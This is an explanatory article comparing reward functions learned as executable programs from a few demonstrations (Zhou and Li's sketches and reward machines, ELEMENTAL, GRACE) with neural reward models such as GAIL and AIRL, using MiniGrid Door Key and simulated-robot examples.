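# Learning reward functions as executable code from few demonstrations, compared with neural reward models

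## Rewards, demonstrations and two ways to represent a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (software that acts, such as a robot's controller) improves by trial and error. After each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In most benchmarks, someone wrote the reward function by hand. Outside benchmarks there is often no reward function, and writing one is slow and easy to get wrong, so researchers also infer reward functions from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For about a decade, researchers have usually represented the inferred reward function as a neural network. The alternative is to represent it as a short computer program that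 a person can read.

### A small task with a key and a door

Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a small grid world in the MiniGrid benchmark. An agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square on the other side. Farama Foundation's *Unlock* is a shorter task that ends at the door. The running example also ends there, after the agent picks up the key and opens the door.

A state is the whole situation at one moment. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes a MiniGrid state as a square grid with three integers per cell, which give the object's type, colour and status (such as whether a door is open, closed or locked), so an 8×8 grid has 192 integers. An action is one of seven moves, such as turning left, stepping forward or picking something up. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a demonstration is a trajectory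 produced by the expert. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent in Door Key sees at most the 7×7 cells in front of it, but a reward function can use the whole grid.

Suppose the reward is 1.0 at every step on which the door is open, 0.1 while the agent holds the key and the door is still shut, and 0 otherwise, and that every attempt lasts 100 steps. The sum over the attempt is the return, and its average over many attempts measures a policy π under a reward r:

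J(π, r) = average of [ r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s₁₀₀) ]

An expert that picks up the key at step 10 and opens the door at step 20 receives 0.1 for each of ten steps and 1.0 for each of the next 81, a total reward of 82. An agent that picks up the key at step 10 but never opens the door receives a total of 9.1.

These numbers also depend on when the attempt ends. If it ended as soon as the door opened, the expert's return would fall to 2.0, and wandering about with the key would become the better policy. Zhou and Li (2021) warn of a similar problem with Door Key in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*. If the reward for picking up the key is larger than the penalty for dropping it, the agent can do both over and over and never reach the goal. The benchmark's own reward avoids this by rewarding only success, with a deduction for the number of steps used. An untrained agent therefore seldom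 receives any reward, which is why the Farama Foundation rates the task as difficult for classical algorithms.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the expert

The most direct use of demonstrations skips the reward. Behavioural cloning trains a policy, by ordinary supervised learning, to output the expert's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that a small mistake takes the agent into a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely, so that errors compound. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A policy cloned from four short trajectories scored about 51, against 3,571 for the expert, and with 25 trajectories it reached 3,384. (Cloning is not always the worse choice. On Reacher, a simulated arm, it needed fewer demonstrations than the method Ho and Ermon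 were proposing.)

A better argument for inferring the reward is that it can train a new agent in a different body or environment, whereas a policy fits only the ones it was learned in. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated four-legged "ant". They inferred a reward from the runs of an intact ant, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy that imitated the intact ant scored −58.8 in the damaged body and did not move forward. An agent trained from scratch in the damaged body on the inferred reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. Training on the benchmark's ground-truth reward gave 315.5, more than twice as much. Zhou and Li likewise used a reward learned on an 8×8 Door Key grid to train new agents on a larger one.

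Ho and Ermon, by contrast, argue that inferring a reward is needlessly indirect and computationally intensive when the only aim is to imitate the expert in the same setting, because a reward does not directly specify which action to take. Their objection seems right for that setting. On benchmark tasks where neither the agent's body nor the environment changed, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between their method, which infers a reward, and Ho and Ermon's, which imitates the expert directly.

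### From the classical objective to GAIL and AIRL

The classical form of IRL looks for a reward under which no policy does better than the expert:

max over R of min over π of [ J(expert, R) − J(π, R) ]

For a fixed candidate reward R, the inner minimum of the objective finds the policy that scores highest on R. The outer maximum then picks the R under which the expert compares best with that policy. If the candidate is "1 for every step on which the key lies on the floor", the expert collects 9 and an agent that does nothing collects 100, so the difference is −91 and the candidate is a poor one. Under the reward defined above, no policy outscores an expert who works as fast as possible, so the difference is 0, the highest possible value. But the candidate "1 for every step with the key in hand" also reaches 0, as does a reward of zero everywhere, so demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

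There is also a practical difficulty. Finding the toughest competitor is a full reinforcement learning problem, and the older algorithms solve it again for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon found a way around this. They proved that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. One can pursue that match directly, with a classifier that measures how far apart the two still are. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks against each other:

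1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the classifier, known as the discriminator D, so that it outputs a value near 1 for the learner's state–action pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy a little so that its actions look more like the expert's to the discriminator (formally, log D serves as a cost to reduce).
4. Repeat until the discriminator can no longer separate the two.

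The discriminator works as a reward during training, but it does not keep. Once the learner matches the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and a constant is no use for training anybody else. Fu and colleagues made this point when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which keeps the loop and changes the form of the discriminator. In the notation of Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a method in which a language model writes the reward as code, it is

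D(s) = exp(r(s)) / ( exp(r(s)) + π(a|s) )

Here r(s) is the reward to be learned and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action a in the record. D is high for the expert and low for the learner, the reverse of GAIL's convention. If the policy gives an action probability 0.2, D is 0.97 when the reward of the state is 2, which strongly indicates the expert, and 0.08 when the reward is −4. The policy's probabilities are given, so the discriminator can improve only by changing r, raising it on expert states (states from the demonstrations) and lowering it on negative states (states from the learner or from random behaviour). The policy then trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to r(s) − log π(a|s), the learned reward plus a bonus for actions that the policy currently finds unlikely.

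At the end of training this discriminator also outputs one half, but one can still extract r from it and reuse it. However, Fu and colleagues show that if r may depend on the action as well as the state, it converges to the expert's preferences among actions in the training environment, which transfer badly. They therefore let the reward depend only on the state and added a second learned function to capture what that reward leaves out. They prove that, for deterministic environments whose true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward equals the true reward up to a constant.

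Fu and colleagues used a neural network for r, but the formula doesn't require one. Sapora and colleagues used a program instead and still scored it with the discriminator.

### The same reward, written twice

A reward program is a reward function written as executable code that takes a state (or a whole trajectory) and returns a number. For the key and the door it can be six lines of Python:

```python
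def reward(state):
    objects, status = state[:, :, 0], state[:, :, 2]
    if ((objects == 4) & (status == 0)).any():  # some door is open
        return 1.0
    key_in_hand = not (objects == 5).any()      # no key left on the grid
    return 0.1 if key_in_hand else 0.0
```

The integers come from Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, where 4 stands for a door, 5 for a key and status 0 for "open". A key disappears from the grid when the agent carries it, so the fifth line checks for possession by testing that no key is on the grid. Each cell holds only one object, so an agent standing in the doorway hides the door, and the reward wrongly drops from 1.0 to 0.1. Someone who knows the encoding can find this fault by reading the code, and can fix it by making the function check that no locked door remains.

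A neural reward model is a reward function stored in the weights of a neural network. For the same task it could take the 192 integers as a list s and compute

r(s) = w₃ · tanh( W₂ tanh( W₁s + b₁ ) + b₂ ) + b₃

where the Ws, the bs and w₃ are tables of weights. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, the size Ho and Ermon used for their discriminators, this makes 19,300 + 10,100 + 101 = 29,501 weights. After enough training the network might return very nearly 1.0, 0.1 and 0 on the same states as the program, but one would not expect to find a particular weight that means "door". Networks in current use can be far larger. For the GAIL baseline on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, Sapora and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model with about half a billion weights.

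A neural reward model can take any array of numbers as input, including raw camera pixels, whereas a reward program needs a state in which the relevant things already have names or codes. When Sapora and colleagues learned rewards for tasks on Android phones, the language model received screenshots while writing the program, but the finished program received only a structured text description of the screen.

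They also differ in how one fits them. A network's output changes smoothly with each weight, so calculus gives the direction in which a small change to all 29,501 weights would reduce the error. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction and repeats. This doesn't work for the program as a whole. If the 4 in the third line becomes 4.01, no cell matches any more, and 4.02 gives the same result, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to change the number. The structure of the code is even harder to fit this way, because no small step adds or removes an "if". Gradients could tune the payoffs 1.0 and 0.1 if the rest stayed fixed. But in the partial programs that Zhou and Li complete, some of the unknown numbers are inside conditions, where the same problem occurs.

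The remaining step is to search for a program by proposing candidates, scoring each against the demonstrations, keeping the good ones and proposing variations on them. MiniGrid has eleven object codes and three door statuses, so there are 11 × 3 × 11 = 363 ways to fill in the three codes in the function above, and a computer can quickly try them all. If the structure of the program can also vary, there are far too many candidates to try, and the methods differ mainly in how they propose them. Zhou and Li train a sampler that learns to favour promising values for the blanks in a program somebody has already outlined. Sapora and colleagues have a language model rewrite whole programs in an evolutionary search.

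### What counts as few, and what programs may cost

Apart from readability, the main attraction of programs is that they seem to need few demonstrations, roughly 1 to 16 in this literature. Zhou and Li used ten on Door Key and found that one did as well. Sapora and colleagues used up to eight per task on BabyAI and eight to twelve on the phone tasks. They compared their programs with GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task on BabyAI and 200 on simulated robots. With only eight demonstrations, they report, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most BabyAI tasks.

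Neural methods can also learn from few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon trained GAIL on between 1 and 25 trajectories of about 50 steps each for most of their tasks, and four were enough to match the expert on Hopper. Only the simulated humanoid had 80 or more. However, GAIL required extensive practice in the simulator, about 25 million steps for Hopper alone. The demonstration counts for programs include only expert trajectories. Sapora and colleagues also supplied about 800 negative trajectories on the phone tasks. Negative examples are usually easy to obtain, and on BabyAI a random agent produced them.

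Sapora and colleagues describe three drawbacks of reward programs that weigh against the saving in demonstrations, though they argue for these in discussion and do not measure them separately. First, programs can be brittle. A small difference in the environment may violate an assumption in the code and make the whole reward fail, whereas a neural network would often get only somewhat worse. Second, programs are poorly suited to perception. "Navigate to the cat" is a simple instruction, but it is hard to write code that checks whether it has been followed. Third, programs may not scale with data, because a network can keep learning patterns from millions of demonstrations that would be hard to state in an explicit program. Whether to use a program therefore depends on whether, for a given task, these drawbacks are outweighed by having a reward that people can read and that a handful of demonstrations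 can pin down.

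## Programs whose structure is given and whose numbers are learned

The search for a reward program is much smaller if a person writes most of the program first. People who know a task can usually list the events that matter, such as picking up the key or opening the door, but they find it harder to say how much reward each event should earn. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li therefore have an engineer write a sketch, which is a program with some of its numbers left as holes. An algorithm then uses demonstrations to fill the holes.

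The idea of a sketch comes from program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs, where users often supply example inputs with the correct outputs. For a reward program, nobody has the correct outputs. A demonstration contains only behaviour, so the algorithm has to assume that this behaviour is the best possible under some setting of the sketch's holes.

### A sketch for the key and the door

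Zhou and Li wrote a sketch with five holes for the full Door Key task, including the walk to the green square. In Python, with H1 to H5 standing for the holes, it looks roughly like this:

```python
def reward(traj):                       # every step so far
    event = pred(traj[-1])              # what the agent has just done
    unlocked = count("unlock_door", traj) > 0
    if event == "reach_goal":
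        return H1
    if event == "unlock_door":
        return H2
    if event == "close_door":
        return 0 if H3 * count("close_door", traj) + H2 < 0 else H3
    if event == "pick_up_key":
        return 0 if unlocked else H4
    if event == "drop_key":
        return 0 if unlocked else H5
    return 0
```

The engineer has to supply the functions `pred`, which turns the latest step into a named event, and `count`, which returns how often an event has happened so far. The program receives the whole trajectory, not just the current state, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier. For example, dropping the key reduces the reward by H5 only while the door is still locked.

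Some settings of the holes would lead to the endless picking up and dropping of the key mentioned earlier. Suppose that H1 = 1, H2 = 0.5, H4 = 0.1 and H5 = −0.05. Zhou and Li use a discount factor of 0.99, which means that a reward loses 1% of its value with every step of delay. An agent that picks up the key, opens the door ten steps later and reaches the goal after another ten collects

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ + 1 × 0.99²⁰ = 1.37

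An agent that repeatedly picks up the key and drops it on the next step gains 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0505 per round. If it does this forever, the discounted total is 0.0505 / (1 − 0.99²) = 2.54. This is more than the agent would get for finishing the task, and the loop's total passes that amount after about 39 rounds. With a penalty of −0.1 for dropping the key, the loop would be worth only 0.05 in total.

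To exclude such cases, the engineer can write inequalities that the holes must satisfy, which Zhou and Li call symbolic constraints. The one that prevents the loop is H4 + H5 ≤ 0. Others require that no event earns more than reaching the goal, that only reaching the goal earns more than unlocking the door, and that closing the door never earns a positive reward. Zhou and Li also want the penalty for closing the door to be mild. (The inequality they print for this, H3 + H2 ≤ 0, would make the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking, so it looks like a sign error.)

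The condition under `close_door` limits the same penalty in another way. If H2 = 0.5 and H3 = −0.1, the program penalises the first five closures and ignores later ones. Without a limit, an untrained agent that keeps opening and closing the door could lose more reward than it gained by unlocking the door, and might learn to stay away from it. The condition also uses two of the unknown numbers to help decide which branch of the program runs. The reward is therefore not a weighted sum of features with learned weights, the form that older IRL methods assumed.

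### How the demonstrations fill the holes

Since gradient descent cannot adjust H2 and H3 inside the condition, Zhou and Li instead adjust a Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability distribution over the values of all the holes. Its mean is the current best guess, and its spread determines how far from that guess the algorithm searches for better values.

They also need a way to judge how well a candidate program explains the demonstrations. A program l gives each trajectory τ a total reward l(τ), which they convert into a probability:

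p(τ | l) ∝ p(τ) · exp(l(τ))

Here p(τ) depends only on how the environment works, and ∝ means "is proportional to". One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A good program is one under which the likely trajectories resemble the expert's. To measure the resemblance, Zhou and Li train a neural reward f alongside the program and combine the two in a discriminator:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + exp(l) )

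where f and l are the rewards that the network and the program give to a single step. This is AIRL's discriminator, except that the program's reward has replaced the policy's probability. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Compute their rewards with the likeliest program, whose holes hold the mean values of the Gaussian, and use these rewards to improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
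3. Draw 16 sets of hole values from the Gaussian, and compute the rewards that each of the resulting 16 programs gives to the same trajectories.
4. Train the network f to make D high on the expert's steps and low on the agent's.
5. Shift the Gaussian towards those of the 16 programs with which the discriminator makes the most mistakes.

The last step needs only a score for each program, so it works even though the programs have no useful slope. If the draws with a more negative H5 tend to score better, the mean of H5 moves down. The trajectories come from the current policy and would not be equally likely under each of the 16 programs, so Zhou and Li weight each trajectory by exp(l(τ)) divided by the policy's probability of producing it.

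Step 5 applies a very large penalty whenever the mean of the Gaussian violates a constraint. Individual draws may still violate constraints, but the penalty strongly pushes the most likely program, which is used to train the policy, toward satisfying them.

After learning, Zhou and Li keep the policy and the most likely program, and discard the neural reward f, a recurrent network with three convolutional layers. Their method therefore uses a neural reward during learning, but nobody has to read or reuse it afterwards.

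### Results in three mazes

Zhou and Li tested the method on Door Key and two harder MiniGrid tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches a row of rooms for a key and then picks up a ball in a locked room. In ObstructedMaze, most of the rooms are locked, the keys lie inside boxes, and balls block the doors. The sketches for these tasks have 8 and 12 holes. Zhou and Li started with ten demonstrations for each task and measured success by the benchmark's own reward, which is at most 1 per attempt.

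On all three tasks, policies trained this way reached high returns with less training than those trained on the benchmark's own reward. Returns for GAIL and GAN-GCL, a related adversarial method with a neural reward, stayed close to zero on Door Key, and both methods also failed on KeyCorridor.

On KeyCorridor, as on Door Key, the policy needed no more training to reach an average return of 0.8 with one demonstration than with ten. On ObstructedMaze, performance changed little down to six demonstrations but dropped sharply with fewer, which Zhou and Li tentatively attribute to the task's greater complexity.

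Programs learned in small mazes could also train new agents in larger ones on all three tasks. The Door Key grid grew to 16×16, KeyCorridor from 6×6 to 10×10 and 16×16, and ObstructedMaze from two rooms to nine. In each case the new agents needed less practice than agents trained on the benchmark's reward. The programs transfer partly because their sketches refer to events rather than to positions on a particular grid. However, the KeyCorridor program rewards only a fixed maximum number of door openings, so Zhou and Li expect it to transfer only if the number of doors does not change too much.

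The sketches for the harder tasks contain a good deal of strategy. The KeyCorridor sketch keeps a list of doors that the agent has already opened and rewards only new ones, up to a limit. In ObstructedMaze, whenever the agent unlocks a door, the program goes back through the record, cancels the rewards since the previous unlocking, and rewards only the steps that made this one possible, such as opening the box that held the right key or moving the ball out of the way. Somebody who understood the maze had to specify which actions count as progress, although the sketches don't specify how the agent should get from one place to another.

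### The same task knowledge as a diagram

An engineer can also provide the structure as a reward machine, a reward function in the form of a finite-state automaton. It has a few named stages, such as "before unlocking" and "after unlocking", connected by arrows that each carry a condition and a reward. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li (2022) extended this format so that conditions and rewards can contain holes and can count past events. They again used demonstrations to fill the holes.

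Their first example separates the effect of the structure from the effect of the numbers. On KeyCorridor, they wrote an ordinary reward machine and set its rewards by hand to sensible-looking values between −0.1 and 1. Agents trained on it achieved nothing in five million steps. Adding counts of past events while keeping the same rewards improved the results. Changing two of the eight values by hand improved them again, and the values inferred from demonstrations did best. The structure therefore made a large difference, but hand-tuned numbers did not work as well as learned ones.

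The fitting procedure is simpler than the one for sketches. It treats the neural reward f as a noisy copy of the reward machine's output. The network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the procedure adjusts the Gaussian over the hole values to reduce the squared difference between the machine's rewards and the network's. With this procedure, a single demonstration was enough on all three tasks, including ObstructedMaze, where the required average return was 0.7. The reward machine for that task follows much the same strategy as the earlier sketch, so the fitting method, more than the maze, may explain why the earlier experiment needed about six demonstrations.

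More elaborate structure did not always help. Zhou and Li designed three reward machines for ObstructedMaze. The one that revises past rewards after each unlocking did best in the two-room version, but the other two did better in the nine-room version. They attribute this to the revision leaving too few rewards for an agent to learn from in a large maze.

### Letting a model draft the features

All of these methods need an engineer who can write the sketch or diagram. In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025) gave part of that job to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. They worked on simulated robots, where the events to name are less obvious than in a maze.

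The model (GPT-4o) receives the Python code that defines what the robot observes, a short description of the task, and a picture of one demonstration. For a walking robot the picture shows several moments of the movement laid over one another. For a robot arm it consists of four key frames, which robotics experts selected. The model then writes a Python function that computes a handful of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on from the state. The reward is their weighted sum:

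r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

Chen and colleagues use the older, linear form that Zhou and Li had moved away from. Its advantage is that the unknown numbers are only multipliers, so gradient descent works. The weights start equal. Chen and colleagues train a policy on the current reward, add up each feature over the policy's trajectories and over the demonstrations, and change each weight in proportion to the difference. A feature's weight rises if the demonstrations contain more of it than the policy's trajectories do. They also rescale the weights after every update so that their absolute values sum to 1, since features on very different scales would otherwise make training unstable.

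The method ends with a self-correction loop. After five weight updates, the model receives the weights, the average length of an attempt, and the average value of each feature for the expert and for the learner. It then rewrites the feature function and the fitting starts again, for three rounds in all.

A simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible shows how this works. In the first round the model proposed forward speed, uprightness and heading. The results were as follows:

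| Feature | Expert | Learner | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (divided by 10) | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
| Heading | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 |

A negative weight on staying upright makes little sense for a runner, and someone reading the weights could also have noticed the problem in the first round. The weight was negative because the procedure matches the expert's averages, and the learner stood slightly straighter than the expert. The learner's attempts also lasted only 691 steps on average, against 1,000 for the expert. In response, the model rescaled all three features and added a fourth, sideways speed. In the second round, the weight on uprightness became positive (0.253), the learner's forward speed rose from 4.0 to 5.04 against the expert's 5.7, and the average attempt lasted 932 steps.

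Chen and colleagues evaluated the method on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a robotics simulator, with five demonstrations per task. Their main competitor was EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward from a text description and no demonstrations. They also ran IRL on the same five demonstrations without the drafted features. The scores below use each task's own measure of success and give the best of three runs:

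| Task | IRL without drafted features | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | ELEMENTAL without the picture | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (walking) | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 8.16 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid (running) | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 4.49 | 5.07 |
| Franka arm (opening a cabinet) | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Allegro hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 18.52 | 23.70 |
| Shadow hand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

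ELEMENTAL did better than EUREKA on eight of the nine tasks, and by 42.3% on average. That average counts the Shadow hand task as a 100% improvement, because EUREKA never produced a reward function that would run on it. The reported scores are also the best of three runs, so they overstate how well both systems typically perform. On the ant task, for which Chen and colleagues also report averages, ELEMENTAL averaged 6.80 and EUREKA 4.44. ELEMENTAL took more computing time, averaging 168 minutes per task compared with 68 for EUREKA.

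The picture of the demonstration seems to matter only on some tasks. Without it, the system failed on the cabinet and the Shadow hand, but its average score on the ant was slightly higher (7.03). Removing the self-correction loop did more damage, lowering the best score to 5.05 on the ant and 0.02 on the Allegro hand.

To test whether GPT-4o simply remembers the rewards published with IsaacGym, Chen and colleagues had EUREKA and ELEMENTAL produce rewards for three variants of the ant task. One reversed the order of the numbers in the state, one reduced gravity by about half, and one required the ant to run backward. EUREKA's scores fell on all three. ELEMENTAL scored about as well as before, or better, with the reversed state and the backward run. It scored lower only under low gravity, where Chen and colleagues expected a drop for any method. This is some evidence that the demonstrations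 contribute information that the model does not already have.

### How much of the saving comes from the person or the prompt

These experiments used few demonstrations, but that count doesn't include the effort and knowledge that went into the sketch, the constraints or the prompt. A few of the experiments give an idea of how much these contributed.

In one experiment, Zhou and Li filled the holes in the sketch with random values that satisfied the constraints, without using demonstrations. They did this three times per task and used the resulting programs as rewards to train agents in the larger mazes. On the 16×16 Door Key grid, all three random programs worked better than the benchmark's own reward, although the learned program was better still. On KeyCorridor, the random programs were worse than the benchmark's reward. In the nine-room ObstructedMaze, they did well early in training,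 but performance then tended to decline. So on the easiest task, the sketch and its constraints provided much of the benefit even without demonstrations. On the harder tasks, the demonstrations added information that the engineer had not supplied.

Removing the engineer's constraints tests how much they help. On the 8×8 Door Key grid, the algorithm found a working program without constraints, but it needed about as much practice as an agent trained on the benchmark's reward, so most of the advantage was gone. With the reward machines, Zhou and Li found that KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze required constraints, but it was enough to state which events should earn a reward and which a penalty. On KeyCorridor, training took less practice with these weaker constraints than with the full set of inequalities, which had apparently ruled out some good values.

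One demonstration does as well as ten on Door Key, perhaps because the extra ones change only the layout, which the sketch ignores. In each, an efficient expert picks up the key once, unlocks the door once and reaches the goal once. The expert has no reason to close the door or to drop the key before using it, so evidence about H3 and H5 has to come from the agent's own failures and from the constraints.

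The comparison with GAIL and GAN-GCL is therefore hard to interpret. Those methods had the same demonstrations but had to discover from raw observations that keys and doors matter. A fairer test would give a neural reward model the same named events and counts as the sketch. Neither paper includes such a test, so their results cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the program format and how much from the information in it.

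Zhou and Li (2024) also provide evidence, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a sketch is not strictly necessary. They returned to Door Key using only neural rewards. Their method considers all the rewards under which the expert does nearly as well as any other policy, searches for the one on which the learner falls furthest behind a second policy, and trains the learner on it. Ten demonstrations were enough to learn the task, and one version of the method needed only one. The grid was smaller, at 6×6, and the method produces a policy that works across many possible rewards, not a readable reward that could be reused in a new maze. Still, the result weakens any claim that learning Door Key from one demonstration requires a program. Zhou and Li had already noted in their paper on reward machines that such efficiency is not uncommon in IRL, citing GAIL's results on some control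 tasks.

The answer is clearer for ELEMENTAL, at least on the robots in the table above. On the ant, with five demonstrations, IRL scored 0.88 without drafted features and 5.05 with features from the first draft, before any self-correction. Most of that difference comes from what GPT-4o learned about walking in training and from its prompt, which contains a description of the task and the code that defines the robot's observations. Sapora and colleagues gave their language model no sketch, task description or environment code, so it had to write the entire program from the trajectories and whatever it had learned in training.

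## A language model that writes the whole reward program

In the methods described so far, an engineer or a prompt specifies what the reward program measures, and demonstrations mostly set its numerical values. In GRACE, developed by Sapora and colleagues at Apple, a language model writes the whole program. The model receives recordings of an expert and of a random agent, writes programs that should score the expert's states higher, and rewrites them wherever the scores are wrong. This process does not use the benchmark's reward.

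After the search, an agent can train with the best program as its reward function. The agent's attempts provide new examples of behaviour that the reward should score low, and the search can resume with these examples added.

### The first drafts

The first prompt contains a random selection of trajectories. It asks the model to work out what counts as success, to look for intermediate progress worth rewarding, and to write code that still works when objects stand elsewhere or face another way. The model replies with a short explanation and a Python class containing three functions:

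- `__init__` runs at the start of each attempt and receives any text that comes with the task, such as the instruction "go to the red ball".
- `reward_fn` takes the current state and returns the reward.
- `debug_fn` takes the current state and returns a line of text, which the model can read when it revises the program.

Each instance of the class lasts for a whole attempt, so the program can record that the agent has already opened a door, even though `reward_fn` receives only the current state.

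A program that receives the words "red" and "ball" in the instruction doesn't have to infer from the recordings which object matters. The search still has to determine how the grid encodes a red ball and what "go to" requires.

Not every state in a demonstration should score high. In the key-and-door task, a demonstration and a random agent's attempt both begin with the key on the floor and the door locked. If every state in the demonstration counted as an expert state, no program could separate the expert states from the negative ones. GRACE therefore has an optional data-cleaning step, in which the language model reads a demonstration and lists the states that solve the task. All the others join the negative states. If the expert opens the door at step 20 and the recording stops there, the demonstration yields one expert state and 19 negative ones.

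Attempts on BabyAI end on success, so Sapora and colleagues could use a simpler rule and count only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state. On the phone tasks, the language model could discard states as unnecessary.

### Scoring a candidate

The search needs a fitness, a number that ranks candidate programs. GRACE takes it from AIRL's discriminator, D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), which should be near 1 on expert states and near 0 on negative ones:

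f(r) = average over expert states of log D(s) + average over negative states of log(1 − D(s))

Both terms are averages, so a few expert states carry as much weight as hundreds of negative ones.

Suppose there is one expert state (the door is open) and one negative state (the key is on the floor), and the policy gives each recorded action probability 0.25. Program A scores the expert state 2 and the negative state 0, while Program B scores them 2 and −2.

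| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| D on the expert state | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| D on the negative state | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| First term, log D | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Second term, log(1 − D) | −1.61 | −0.43 |
| Fitness | −1.64 | −0.47 |

Program A loses most of its fitness on the negative state because it gives that state a reward of 0. With π = 0.25, a reward of 0 means the discriminator assigns an 80% probability that the state came from the expert. Lowering the reward to −2 recovers much of the lost fitness.

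A discriminator's output is below 1, so both logarithms are negative and the fitness cannot exceed 0. Yet Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE reaches a "fitness of 1.0", which they explain as giving every expert state a higher value than the negative states. That describes ranking accuracy, a different measure. Programs A and B both have a ranking accuracy of 1.0, but their fitness differs by more than 1.

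The two measures can rank programs differently. A program that returns −1.39 for every state makes D equal to 0.5 everywhere and has a fitness of −1.39. (The two numbers match only by coincidence.) It doesn't distinguish between states, but the formula scores it higher than program A. One of the BabyAI programs printed in the paper returns values between 0 and 100, so at π = 0.25 its negative states alone would bring its fitness to −1.61 or lower, below that of the constant program. It is therefore unclear how closely the search followed the printed formula, and it may have selected programs partly by ranking accuracy.

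### Choosing parents and rewriting them

The published settings give a population of 20 programs and 100 generations. One generation works as follows:

1. Draw a parent program at random, with a probability proportional to exp(f).
2. Ask the language model to rewrite it.
3. Repeat until there are 20 new programs.
4. Pool the old and new programs and keep the 20 with the highest fitness.

With only programs A and B in the population, the first step picks B with probability exp(−0.47) / (exp(−0.47) + exp(−1.64)), or about 76%. This is a mild preference. Even a perfect program, with a fitness close to 0, would be only four times as likely to become a parent as the constant program above. Weaker programs thus get a chance to contribute a useful idea, as long as they survive the fourth step. (The settings also list an elite of 4, which does not appear in the algorithm itself.)

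Sapora and colleagues report an average of about 2,000 model calls for each simulated robot, which agrees with 20 rewrites in each of 100 generations. The average was the same for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model. Ranking the candidates takes little computation by comparison, because the computer only has to run each program on states it has already recorded.

The search is guided mainly by how programs are rewritten, a step the paper calls mutation. A traditional evolutionary algorithm changes code at random, and nearly every random change to a Python program breaks it or makes no difference. GRACE instead prompts a language model with the parent's source code, a sample of states that the parent scored incorrectly, and the number it returned for each. The prompt may also contain a description of the environment or the output of `debug_fn`. Some of the content varies at random.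 For example, the prompt is set to include an expert trajectory with probability 0.25.

The paper's appendix shows what ten iterations did to a program that reads BabyAI instructions. In the abridged version below, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
  colour_words = {
      "red": 0, "green": 1, "blue": 2,
-     "yellow": 3,
+     "purple": 3,
+     "yellow": 4,
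      "orange": 5,
+     "grey": 5,
  }

  if "ball" in txt:
      return "ball"
+ if "box" in txt:
+     return "box"
  return "key"
```

The first version had the wrong number for yellow, so if the instruction was to go to the yellow ball, the program looked for a purple one. The new numbers for purple, yellow and grey match those in the Farama Foundation's source code for MiniGrid, on which BabyAI is built. According to a comment in the program, the model added grey because that colour code appeared in a trajectory. The program still has an entry for orange, which isn't a MiniGrid colour, but this is harmless unless an instruction mentions orange.

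The last two lines fix a different mistake. The first version treated every object other than a ball as a key, so when an instruction mentioned a box, the program looked for keys and would have given the wrong scores to states from that task.

Mutations can also change the program's success condition. An early version of another BabyAI program returned 100 when the agent was within one cell of the target, and also when the target had vanished from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version returns 100 only when the target is in the cell directly in front of the agent. Otherwise, it returns 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of cells to the nearest target, or 0 if no target is visible.

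Some mistakes survive because no training example exposes them. The later version still uses code 3 for a door and 8 for a box, but MiniGrid uses 4 and 7. Given an instruction to go to a box, the program would search for code 8, which stands for a goal square, and would return 0 for the whole attempt if the grid had none. The fitness cannot reveal the wrong codes as long as the training examples involve only balls and keys, whose codes are right.

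### Statistics for states without obvious objects

A simulated robot's state is a list of positions, angles and speeds, and a reader can learn very little from a single state. For these tasks, the language model wrote a debug function that compares the expert states with the negative states as two groups. For each number in the state, the function computes the mean, the spread, several percentiles and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the typical spread. The next mutation prompt can include this summary.

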